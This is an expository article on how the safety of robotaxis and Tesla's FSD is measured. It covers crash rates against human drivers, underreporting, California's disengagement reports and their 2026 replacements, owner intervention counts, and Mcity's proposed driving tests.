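Finally, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Tesla prefers to compare FSD with its manually driven cars. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) gives February figures of one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas that people drove with active safety features on. Against those cars, FSD's advantage falls from eightfold to about 2.4-fold. This comparison is fairer, but every crash that an alert driver prevented still counts in the software's favor.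 In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery".

Tesla has since published separate evidence for Europe, including data on customers' driving in five countries between April and August 2026, as EVWire described. On its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". This wording excludes collisions that Tesla attributes to other causes, whereas Waymo and IIHS count crashes regardless of fault. Even if there had been no collisions of any kind, 793,000 miles would be too few to rule out a rate as high as 3.8 per million miles, which is close to the rate that IIHS found for American drivers.

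Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record, and journalists have had to estimate much of it. Fortune (2026) divided 14 crashes in Austin by the estimated 800,000 miles the service had driven by mid-January. That gives one crash per 57,000 miles, four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla reports for average drivers. But a crash that a company must report to NHTSA may be too slight to appear in a human driver's record. If only 22 percent of the crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS data, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, which is close to the human average. That percentage came from other fleets under older reporting rules and may not apply to Tesla. The crashes are so few, and the mileage so uncertain, that the robotaxis' true crash rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers.

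### Crashes that people don't report

Underreporting mostly makes robotaxis look worse than human drivers, because companies face fines for leaving out a crash, while drivers often face higher insurance premiums for reporting one. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. Adding those and the missing injury crashes to the IIHS data would raise the human rate from 4.06 to about 8 crashes per million miles, slightly above Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4. But that comparison would assume that people's unreported crashes are as minor as the scrapes robotaxi companies have to report, and nobody has good evidence for that.

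Insurance claims provide a separate check because they do not depend on anyone calling the police. In a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million miles. One objection to Waymo's main comparison, as to Tesla's, is that the company's cars are fairly new while the human drivers use cars of all ages. In the same study, however, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

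Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products, complained that NHTSA's latest amendment did little about underreporting by companies. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal noted in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla receives no automatic data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. Its statistics could therefore be missing the most violent crashes. This mainly concerns privately owned cars, since a robotaxi operator would quickly notice that one of its vehicles had stopped responding.

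### Which human driver?

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the average does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe". They defend the average as a description of how people really drive. It is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce crashes.

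A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but researchers would have to know how many miles such people drive as well as how often they crash. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but no one records how many miles people drive sober. Waymo therefore uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road to study how well its cars avoid collisions, not to calculate crash rates. It would also like to compare itself with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but no public data cover their crashes and miles in enough detail.

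Careful drivers' crash rate hasn't been measured, but based on the IIHS figures, they would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. If they crashed half as often as average, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent lower than theirs.

Koopman argues for comparing self-driving cars with a "careful and competent" driver, who adjusts to the situation before anything goes wrong. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo argued that the incident showed the safety benefit of its system, because the car had braked before impact. But a careful driver who saw the double-parked cars and a crossing guard might already have been driving more slowly, and the child might not have been hurt.

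*Better Than Whom?* (2026), a Changing Lanes newsletter essay in favor of automated driving, is sympathetic to Koopman's standard but argues that it is hard to apply. After any crash, a critic can say that a more careful driver would have slowed down, so a company could never defend itself. Companies might respond by avoiding busy streets. A higher standard could also delay robotaxis that are already safer than the drunk and distracted drivers they would replace. The essay proposes requiring extra caution in places that regulators can specify in advance, such as school zones and construction sites, and having companies disclose what the car perceived in other incidents. That seems sensible, but it requires examining how a car drove, which a crash rate can't show.

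### Researchers who remain unconvinced

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) reported that several independent researchers did not accept Waymo's safety claims. Henry Liu, who heads the University of Michigan's Mcity research center, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo pointed to its downloadable files, which list each crash, its category and the miles driven in each area. Anyone can use them to repeat the company's calculation. Liu's complaint is still partly justified, because Waymo supplies the mileage figures, which the IIHS researchers also had to rely on.

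Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both Waymo and IIHS exclude freeways from the human data, which partly answers the objection. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for this difference.

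Koopman was concerned about the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty. If a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the rest, it has on average a third as many people on board as a taxi that always has a driver and has one passenger half the time. He would expect a third as much harm to occupants, even if both were driven equally well. This could explain part of the reduction in injuries, but not the similar reduction in airbag crashes, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

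Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, looked only at deaths. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Raifman compared this rate of one fatal crash per 64 million miles unfavorably with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. The comparison is shaky because the national figure counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. On ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and by that measure Waymo did better. Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough to settle the question, and Koopman thought a clear answer would take around 2 billion miles.

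Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, argued that a company cannot simply claim that its car is safe without explaining "the nature of human babysitting", meaning the role of its remote staff. Waymo replied that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practices. Such an audit can show that staff work properly, but not how many crashes would have happened without them. That number hardly matters to a passenger, since the staff are part of the service, but it matters to someone comparing two companies' software.

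### An attempt at common rules

Many of these disputes are about method. In 2025, fifteen researchers published the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist for studies of this kind. Several were from Waymo, and two were among the three who wrote the IIHS study. They recommended that researchers reconcile the different reporting rules for robotaxis and human drivers, and match the two groups as closely as the data allow.

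A common mistake is to compare the number of robotaxis that crash with the number of crashes among human drivers, since one crash can involve several vehicles. Waymo notes that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Robotaxi companies count each of their vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Measured against the first, a robotaxi fleet that drove exactly as well as the average human would appear to crash about 75 percent more often than humans do.

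The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which is the measure Tesla uses. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles between crashes on roads where human drivers average 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than human drivers do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

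Waymo published an assessment of its own study against the checklist, and work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Tesla's FSD figures would do badly on it because they compare different kinds of crash. However, following the checklist is voluntary, and good methods can't make up for mileage data that a company doesn't release.

### Why crash records can't yet rank companies

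Waymo is the only company that publishes mileage in enough detail for a study like the one from IIHS. For other companies, researchers can describe crashes but not say how often they happen. Teoh and colleagues found that 29 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes were T-bone collisions, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, researchers can't tell whether Cruise was worse at intersections or had fewer crashes of other kinds. Tesla publishes a total for its robotaxi miles, but researchers can't use it to calculate a reliable driverless crash rate because it may include supervised miles.

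NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes with FSD. If a company had withheld all its narratives, the IIHS researchers could not have decided which of its crashes were police-reportable. Without the software version, outsiders also can't tell whether a rise in crashes followed an update.

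The crash-reporting rules changed in June 2025, the month Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact. Now they can leave out a crash if another vehicle hits their car and the damage is $1,000 or less, unless it meets one of the conditions for a five-day report. This removes many trivial incidents. In 429 of the 736 crashes that IIHS examined, the automated car was standing still, and the researchers judged 14 percent of those 429 to be police-reportable. But nearly all of Tesla's robotaxi crashes fall under the new rules, while Waymo's earlier crashes were reported under the old ones, so a simple count would favor Tesla.

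Limiting the comparison to crashes with injuries only partly solves the problem. Waymo describes every alleged injury as reportable, but under the wording of NHTSA's current order, a company need not report a light rear-end bump that leaves a passenger with a sore neck if the passenger doesn't go to the hospital and the damage is small. Such cases are probably few, but being hit from behind is a common kind of crash for Waymo. Airbag crashes are a safer choice because companies had to report them both before and after the order changed.

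Even if every company published its mileage, a fair ranking by crash rate would have to compare companies within the same city, on the same kinds of road. Measuring how far each company's rate falls below that of local human drivers would allow for some cities being more dangerous than others, but Waymo's results show that this adjustment is not enough. Its injury crash rate is 71 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 90 percent below it in San Francisco. Both figures rest on more than 50 crashes, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. If one company drove only in Phoenix and another only in San Francisco, and both used Waymo's system, the second would seem far better by this measure.

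### Proposals for mandatory mileage and a national repository

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and place, and separate driverless miles from those a person supervised. In June 2026, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA for much the same, along with fleet sizes, road types and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, such as cars blocking emergency vehicles or passing stopped school buses. Waymo told Axios that it supports more thorough reporting (*Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*).

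NHTSA had already declined to make such changes for now. When it sought to renew its authority to collect the reports, it received fourteen comments, most of which supported the program but proposed changes. NHTSA replied in its May notice that it would keep the order in its current form, partly because many of the proposals would give companies more work or require a costly overhaul of the system. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and people could raise mileage again when it publishes a draft.

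The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association has proposed a national data repository as part of a wider federal law on automated vehicles. The repository could put crash records in one place, but it would help compare self-driving cars with human drivers only if companies also had to report how many miles their cars drive. The legislation was stalled in Congress when Axios reported on it in the summer of 2026.

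States may set their own reporting rules before NHTSA finishes its regulation. California already requires companies to report miles to its regulators, and Virginia's transportation department (VDOT) warned NHTSA that other states might set up their own programs if federal reporting became weaker. A company could then face a different definition of a crash in each state where it operates. The current federal order expires in April 2028, so NHTSA must finish its regulation or renew the order by then to keep the only national source of crash reports.

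## Disengagements and other counts that stand in for crashes

Crashes are too rare to show quickly how safe a self-driving car is, so people have looked for something to count that happens more often. For more than a decade, starting in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads report their disengagements, or switches from automated to manual driving. Companies also reported their miles, so journalists could divide one number by the other and rank the companies every year.

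### What companies had to count

For a car with a safety driver, the rule counted a disengagement if there was a "failure of the autonomous technology" or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, it counted one if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the system off. The full wording is in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

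The rule did not define a failure, so each company decided for itself what counted as one. In November 2017, journalists saw two Cruise cars stop behind a taco truck and a bus and wait until the safety drivers steered around them. Two days later, Morgan Stanley analysts saw two similar hesitations. In Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up*, auto-industry analyst Edward Niedermeyer wrote that he found none of the four in Cruise's report to the state. The cars were still working out what to do when the drivers took over, so apparently these did not count as failures. Cruise did report more than 100 other disengagements that year.

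The California DMV seems to have read its own rule more broadly. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations, it wrote that the old requirement had covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". On that reading, Cruise should have reported all four.

Safety drivers take over whenever they are worried, and often nothing was wrong. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (Templeton, 2022) explains that the more sophisticated teams recreate the situation in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the takeover. Templeton suspected that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only the takeovers that mattered for safety. Companies also chose which of their software's many internal warnings were serious enough to make the car hand over control.

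The causes companies gave for disengagements were no easier to compare. According to the law firm Fenwick (2020), some companies used "perception discrepancy" for a failure to detect an object correctly, while Valeo called a similar error "false detection of object". Toyota's research institute put almost everything under "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a label for any kind of disengagement. Toyota's cars averaged one disengagement every 0.62 miles in 2019, while Waymo's averaged one every 13,219 miles. Toyota's software was surely less mature, but part of the gap probably came from how the two companies counted.

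### The annual ranking

Waymo usually drove the most miles per disengagement, with 5,596 in 2017, 11,017 in 2018 and 29,945 in 2020. Cruise was far behind in 2017, at roughly 1,270 miles, but had almost caught up by 2020, at 28,520. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse" and ranked 29 companies from best to worst.

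The top of that list depended on very few disengagements. Waymo had 21 in 2020 and Cruise had 27. Allowing only for chance, Waymo's true figure could have been anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement, and Cruise's from about 20,000 to 43,000, so the data could not show which was better. AutoX, a Chinese company, came third with 20,367 miles per disengagement, but it had only two disengagements, in 40,734 miles. Its true figure could have been anywhere from 5,600 to 168,000 miles. WeRide also had two disengagements, in 13,014 miles, and its figure rose from 152 miles per disengagement to 6,507 in a single year.

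### How the better system can score worse

More miles would have reduced the role of luck but left a bigger problem, which is that companies tested on different roads. Suppose that Developer B's system is twice as good as Developer A's everywhere. On freeways, B has one disengagement per 100,000 miles and A has one per 50,000. On city streets, B has one per 2,000 miles and A has one per 1,000. However, A does 95 percent of its driving on freeways, while B does 80 percent of its driving in the city. This is what they would report, on average, after 100,000 miles each:

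| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway miles | 95,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway disengagements | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| City miles | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| City disengagements | 5 | 40 |
| All disengagements | 6.9 | 40.2 |
| Miles per disengagement | about 14,500 | about 2,500 |

Company A looks nearly six times better than Company B overall, although it is half as good on each type of road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because city streets produce far more disengagements than freeways, so the overall figure mostly reflects how much city driving each company did.

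Applying each developer's freeway and city rates to an even split of freeway and city miles gives A about 1,960 miles per disengagement and B about 3,920, which is the correct ratio. But this requires knowing how many miles each company drove on each kind of road. California's reports gave the location of each disengagement but only the total miles driven, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and cities.

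Road mixes also change from year to year. Waymo's figure dropped sharply in 2021, when the company moved its testing from Silicon Valley to the much busier streets of San Francisco. It switched to a new Jaguar vehicle at about the same time, and Templeton could not tell how much of the drop came from each change. When Waymo stopped using freeways in November 2026, five of its 13 operating areas were affected (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). If Developer A did the same, its figure would immediately fall from 14,500 miles to 1,000 with no change in its software.

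### Bad incentives, and the case for imperfect data

A company could use this arithmetic to make its record look better. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives they create. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there. To look even better, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles" in the state and do his real testing somewhere else. If Developer A raised its share of freeway driving from 95 to 99 percent, it would report about 33,600 miles per disengagement, more than Waymo did in 2020, without improving its technology.

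Templeton worried about how disengagement counts would affect safety drivers. The public is safest if companies tell drivers to take over whenever anything seems "at all scary", but every unnecessary takeover made a company's count worse. A company could improve its ranking by asking drivers to wait a little longer. There is no evidence in these sources that any company did this, but a regulator should not reward it.

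Developers complained about the reports every year. Waymo said in 2021 that the numbers had "limited value" for judging its system or telling it apart from others, because its test program used different vehicles, software and environments for different purposes. This is a good objection, since testing is meant to find faults and a company that looks for difficult situations will find more faults. But companies also used the numbers when they were flattering. That same week, Cruise advertised its 28,520 miles and said it had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of the year. Its chief executive had earlier predicted that Cruise would take "the number one spot".

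The main defense of the reports was that there was nothing else. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot but "the only standardized measure" of the technology, and Crowe called them the best information available. Fenwick criticized them but noted that other states required almost no reporting.

Calling the reports "standardized" was too generous, because companies filled in the same form but counted different things. The reports were still useful for seeing who was testing in California and how much, and for distinguishing a prototype that needed help every few miles from a system that could drive for thousands. Templeton thought they were good enough to identify immature projects. It was a mistake to use them to rank the leading companies, because differences in counting, roads and luck were larger than the gaps between those companies.

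Disengagement rates also gave little warning about Cruise, whose rate was within 5 percent of Waymo's in 2020 and improved to about 40,000 miles per disengagement in 2021. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV got the company to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV then revoked Cruise's permit, following claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video too early. Regulators acted because of blocked streets, a serious crash and doubts about the company's honesty, none of which appeared in its disengagement rate. This is only one company's history, so it can't show that disengagements have no predictive value.

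By the end, the reports also left out most of the driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, where Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025. All companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. When the DMV released those last figures, it said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026)).

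### What California counts now

The DMV first planned to expand the disengagement reports. The draft rules from January (California DMV (2026)) still show deleted passages that would have required monthly reports with the software version and a cause chosen from a fixed list. These changes would have fixed some of the faults that Fenwick described. But the industry was "collectively opposed", arguing that many disengagements are routine and have little to do with safety, and the DMV agreed.

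On April 28, 2026, the California DMV replaced disengagements with several other measures, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company's permit determines which measures it has to report. Some apply only to testing, while others also apply to commercial service, which the DMV calls deployment.

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
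|---|---|---|
| Braking event | Speed drops by at least 3 meters per second, with braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Companies testing, with or without a safety driver |
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person, on site or remotely | Driverless testing and Level 4 deployment |
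| System failure | A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably and a person takes over | Testing with a safety driver and Level 3 deployment |
| Vehicle miles traveled | Miles driven in autonomous mode | All permit holders |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | All permit holders |

Companies must also send the state their federal crash reports. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30 (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Too little time has passed to check whether companies that do well on the new measures also crash less.

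**Braking events** have the clearest definition. The car has to slow at a rate of at least about half the acceleration of gravity and lose at least 6.7 miles per hour. Sensors can measure both, so the company doesn't have to judge whether the event was serious. Hard braking matters because other drivers may run into the car from behind. The legislators' briefing cites a study in which 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

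A hard stop may be a mistake or the right response to a child in the road. Companies must report what kind of object the car braked for, or that it recognized none, which should help identify needless stops. However, the report relies on the software's own classification, so if the software misclassified a plastic bag as a pedestrian, the report would list a pedestrian.

An earlier draft had no speed-limit condition. The DMV added one because unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads and because it did not want the public to misread harmless stops, so the measure does not cover many of the city streets where robotaxis drive.

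The condition also brings back the road-mix problem. Companies report braking events only on faster roads but report miles on all roads. Suppose two companies each have one event per 1,000 miles on faster roads. If one does 80 percent of its driving there and the other 20 percent, their overall figures will be one event per 1,250 miles and one per 5,000. The second company will look four times better, although its cars brake hard just as often on faster roads. Requiring companies to report mileage by speed limit would solve this.

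A developer could also game a fixed threshold by programming its cars to brake just below it, which would be dangerous if they sometimes needed to stop harder. Companies testing their cars have the strongest incentive to do this, because they must submit a year of braking data when they apply for a deployment permit (California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). Companies don't have to report braking events from commercial services, so nobody can use these events to compare Waymo's paid rides with a newcomer's tests.

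**Immobilizations**, or stranded cars, are closer to what cities complain about. Until 2026, the DMV learned of them only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck and whether it was on rail tracks, blocking an emergency vehicle or near other stuck cars from the same fleet.

The definition is open to interpretation, though. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the legislators' briefing, the cars eventually finished their trips. Under the wording in the table, a car that got moving again after advice from a remote worker would not count, however long it had blocked the street. Yet the January draft lists a remote assistant's command as one way to clear a stopped car. So one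 company could report such stops while another left them out, as happened with disengagements.

Location and luck matter here too. A company that happened not to be operating in San Francisco that night would have a much better record for the year. Some immobilizations are not the software's fault. In 2023, for example, activists stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

**System failures** are the nearest replacement for disengagements and have much the same weakness. A company reports a takeover only if the safety driver was responding to a malfunction or a degraded system. This excludes the precautionary takeovers that made the old figures noisy, but the company still decides which takeovers were precautionary. It could also argue that a car that misjudged a gap in traffic had not malfunctioned, because every component was working as designed. A passenger may learn more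 from such a mistake than from a broken sensor. Companies must report a broad category of cause, but not the software version, which the abandoned proposal would have required.

**Police notices** are the only new measure in which someone outside the company decides that an event has occurred. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The number of notices depends on how many officers are around and how interested they are in robotaxis, so two fleets that commit violations at the same rate in different cities could have very different totals. A notice carries no set penalty, and according to the legislators' briefing, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

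The mileage reports may prove the most useful, because they cover commercial service and provide the denominator needed to turn the other counts into rates. But the rules require only totals for each type of permit, and companies may ask the DMV to keep confidential business information out of the public version of their submissions.

The new measures are better than the old one for supervising a single company, because the DMV can see whether the company's cars get stuck more often than last month and demand an explanation. They are not yet much better for comparing companies, mainly because of the missing data on roads. Templeton would probably not mind, since he argued that the government's job is to protect the public, not to satisfy curiosity about which team is ahead. But passengers choosing between two services have a practical reason to want that comparison.

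### Counting interventions in Teslas

Tesla was missing from California's rankings because companies did not have to report tests of systems below Level 3, and Tesla classes FSD as Level 2. Templeton, who used an early version in his own car, pointed out that the other companies' test cars needed supervision too. Uber had earlier made the same argument as Tesla, and the DMV rejected it because it judged a system by what the company was trying to build. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can consider a company's demonstrations and media reports when it decides whether a vehicle is autonomous.

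Without official figures, outsiders have done their own counts. In 2024, the vehicle-testing company AMCI Testing drove a Tesla with FSD for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, country roads, mountain roads and freeways in Southern California. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. The test was independent and its result was published, but it covered only one developer and software that Tesla has since replaced.

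With 75 interventions, the sample was large enough that chance alone could have moved the average distance between them only to somewhere between about 11 and 17 miles. The choice of roads could have moved it much further, since a tester who drove all 1,000 miles on freeways would probably have intervened far less often. The same distance would be too short to test a much better system. A car that needed help once every 10,000 miles would have a 90 percent chance of finishing without an intervention, so it would usually look the same as a car that needed help a tenth as often.

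Long drives without an intervention have the same limitation. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported traveling 2,732 miles across the United States without taking over once. This was an impressive improvement on 2024, but it shows with 95 percent confidence only that the car needed help less than about once every 900 miles on similar routes, mostly freeway. And if many owners attempt such a drive, the public will mostly hear about the one who succeeds.

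Owners also record their miles and takeovers on tracking websites and mark the takeovers they consider critical, such as those that prevented a collision or stopped the car from running a red light. These sites gather far more miles than one testing company can, from many places and soon after each software release. But the drivers are volunteers who decide where to use the system and which takeovers count as critical. If cautious owners give up on FSD and enthusiasts keep logging, the average will improve even if the software doesn't. The trackers are most informative when the same people drive the same routes before and after an update.

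In all these counts, once a person intervenes, no one can know what the car would have done next. A nervous tester who takes over early records a failure where a relaxed one would have waited and seen the car correct itself. Templeton thought in 2022 that Tesla would rank among the poorer performers in California's table, but acknowledged that there was no way to tell which of its customers' interventions had been necessary.

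This is also why supervised results can't predict how a car will perform without a supervisor. In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary streets had one police-reportable crash per 246,000 miles. A car that needed a takeover every 10,000 miles could match them unsupervised only if no more than about one takeover in 25 had prevented such a crash. For a car that needed one every 13 miles, the limit would be about one in 19,000. The real proportion could be high or low, depending on whether the car would have hit something, stopped safely or only inconvenienced the driver behind.

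In October 2021, a Pony.ai car was driving in California with nobody at the wheel when a tiny rounding error caused its software to wrongly detect a loss of position and shut down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign. With an alert safety driver, the same fault might have been one more disengagement in the annual report. In 2020, Pony.ai had averaged one disengagement every 10,738 miles, the fourth-best figure in the state.

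## Driving tests run by an outside examiner

Crash rates and disengagement counts depend on where a company drives. In a driving test, an examiner chooses the situations and puts every car through them, so a company can't improve its result by keeping to easy roads. The examiner can also stage dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a bad moment, instead of waiting for them to happen.

Researchers at the University of Michigan have worked on such a test since 2019. They run Mcity, a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts where companies and government agencies try out self-driving cars.

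### The comparison with a driver's license

People have to pass a test before they drive alone, and many think self-driving cars should too. *Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, a Scientific American article by an engineer who develops autonomous shuttles, compares the idea to drug trials. Regulators approve a medicine because it works and does little harm, even if nobody fully understands how it works. The article proposes testing software and human drivers many times in the same situations and certifying any car that does at least as well as the people.

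The ordinary human driving exam would show much less about a self-driving car. In April 2024, Hyundai and its partner Motional gave a robotaxi a simulated version of Nevada's license exam. InsideEVs' *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In Las Vegas* reports that it passed without a mistake on a closed course with other traffic. Electronics360's *The day a robotaxi passed a driver’s license test* (2024) instead describes a drive through the crowded Las Vegas Strip area, with an agent from the state's motor vehicle department giving directions. Both accounts describe a single drive, and Motional said its goal was to build trust.

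A human driving exam can be short because the examiner takes many abilities for granted. Somebody who can stop at a sign and turn left will almost certainly also understand a police officer waving traffic around a crash, but software may not. The shuttle engineer therefore wanted stricter tests for self-driving cars, with wrong-way drivers, temporary construction zones and officers whose signals contradict the traffic lights. Even for human drivers, the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* describes current exams as "not strong predictors of driving safety".

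### The Mcity ABC test

Mcity (2019) outlined its first test, the ABC test, as a possible voluntary standard for cars that had not yet driven on public roads. ABC stands for accelerated evaluation, which concentrates on the most common risky situations; behavior competence, which covers a wide range of situations; and corner cases, which push a car toward the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

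In *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test* (2020), Huei Peng, who was Mcity's director, worked out the behavior competence part of the test in detail. Peng started from a list of 50 situations. The examiner would use only those the car could encounter where its developer intended it to drive, so a shuttle with no roundabout on its route would not be tested on one.

Peng sorted the versions of each situation into easy, moderate and hard according to how people brake. In a study of 107 drivers, 99 percent of slowdowns were gentler than 0.23 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), 99.9 percent were gentler than 0.41 g, and 99.99 percent were gentler than 0.65 g. Peng combined these figures with reaction times of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, respectively. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car going 30 miles per hour, the case is easy at more than about 157 feet, moderate down to 91 feet and hard down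 to 55 feet. At shorter distances, Peng counted a crash as unavoidable and left the case out.

To keep the tests equally difficult, the examiner would give every car the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases, but would draw the exact distances and speeds at random for each car and keep them secret. Peng wanted to stop manufacturers from preparing only for the published test conditions, as he said they commonly did with driver assistance systems.

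Peng scored safety as pass or fail. A car would fail if it came closer to another road user than an agreed limit. He also wanted a five-star rating for "roadmanship", meaning how normal the driving looks to other people. His team had watched 2,000 left turns at one intersection, where drivers had to judge the gap before the next oncoming car. Nobody turned when the gap was under 3 seconds, and everybody turned when it was over 7.5 seconds. A robotaxi that always waited for a ten-second gap would be safe, but it would hold up the cars behind it and lose stars.

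For the general public, Peng recommended giving each car one pass-or-fail result and one star rating, which is very close to what the passenger in Austin is missing. He offered his numbers only as rough examples. The University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) reported that Mcity first demonstrated the test in June 2021. The test was voluntary, and Metromode's *By creating safety best practices, Mcity builds public trust in AVs* described Peng as content to leave safety testing to researchers and their industry partners, without a government mandate.

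In October 2024, Henry Liu, who now heads Mcity and has also criticized Waymo's crash studies, called for a national driver's test, with government involvement, that self-driving cars would have to pass before using public roads. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, listed some of the skills Liu had in mind, such as turning left without a green arrow and yielding to a small pedestrian. Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. He responded to the complaint that regulation slows innovation by saying that a basic test should be "small cake" for any company confident enough to deploy on a large scale, and that passing it would reduce resistance from cities.

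In 2025, Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, made a milder proposal in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*. Companies or third parties could run the Michigan tests at any suitable site, and manufacturers that passed could certify themselves. This would fit American law more easily, but it would still let manufacturers test their own cars.

### Set situations at graded risk

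The current version of the test has two parts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes the method, and a companion paper gives results. One part of the test, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a license exam. The examiner tests each driving skill on a list at several levels of danger.

One skill is responding to a car that cuts in. The researchers used 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to learn at what distances and speeds they happen. Each test case is defined by how far ahead the other car is when it starts to move over and the difference in speed between the two cars. From these, the researchers calculate how hard the tested car has to brake to avoid a collision, and compare that with how hard people braked in the recordings.

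A case is low-risk if between 10 and 80 percent of the recorded drivers braked at least as hard as the case requires, medium-risk if between 1 and 10 percent did, and high-risk if fewer than 1 percent did. The examiner skips cases in which the car would hardly need to react and cases that would require harder braking than any recorded driver managed.

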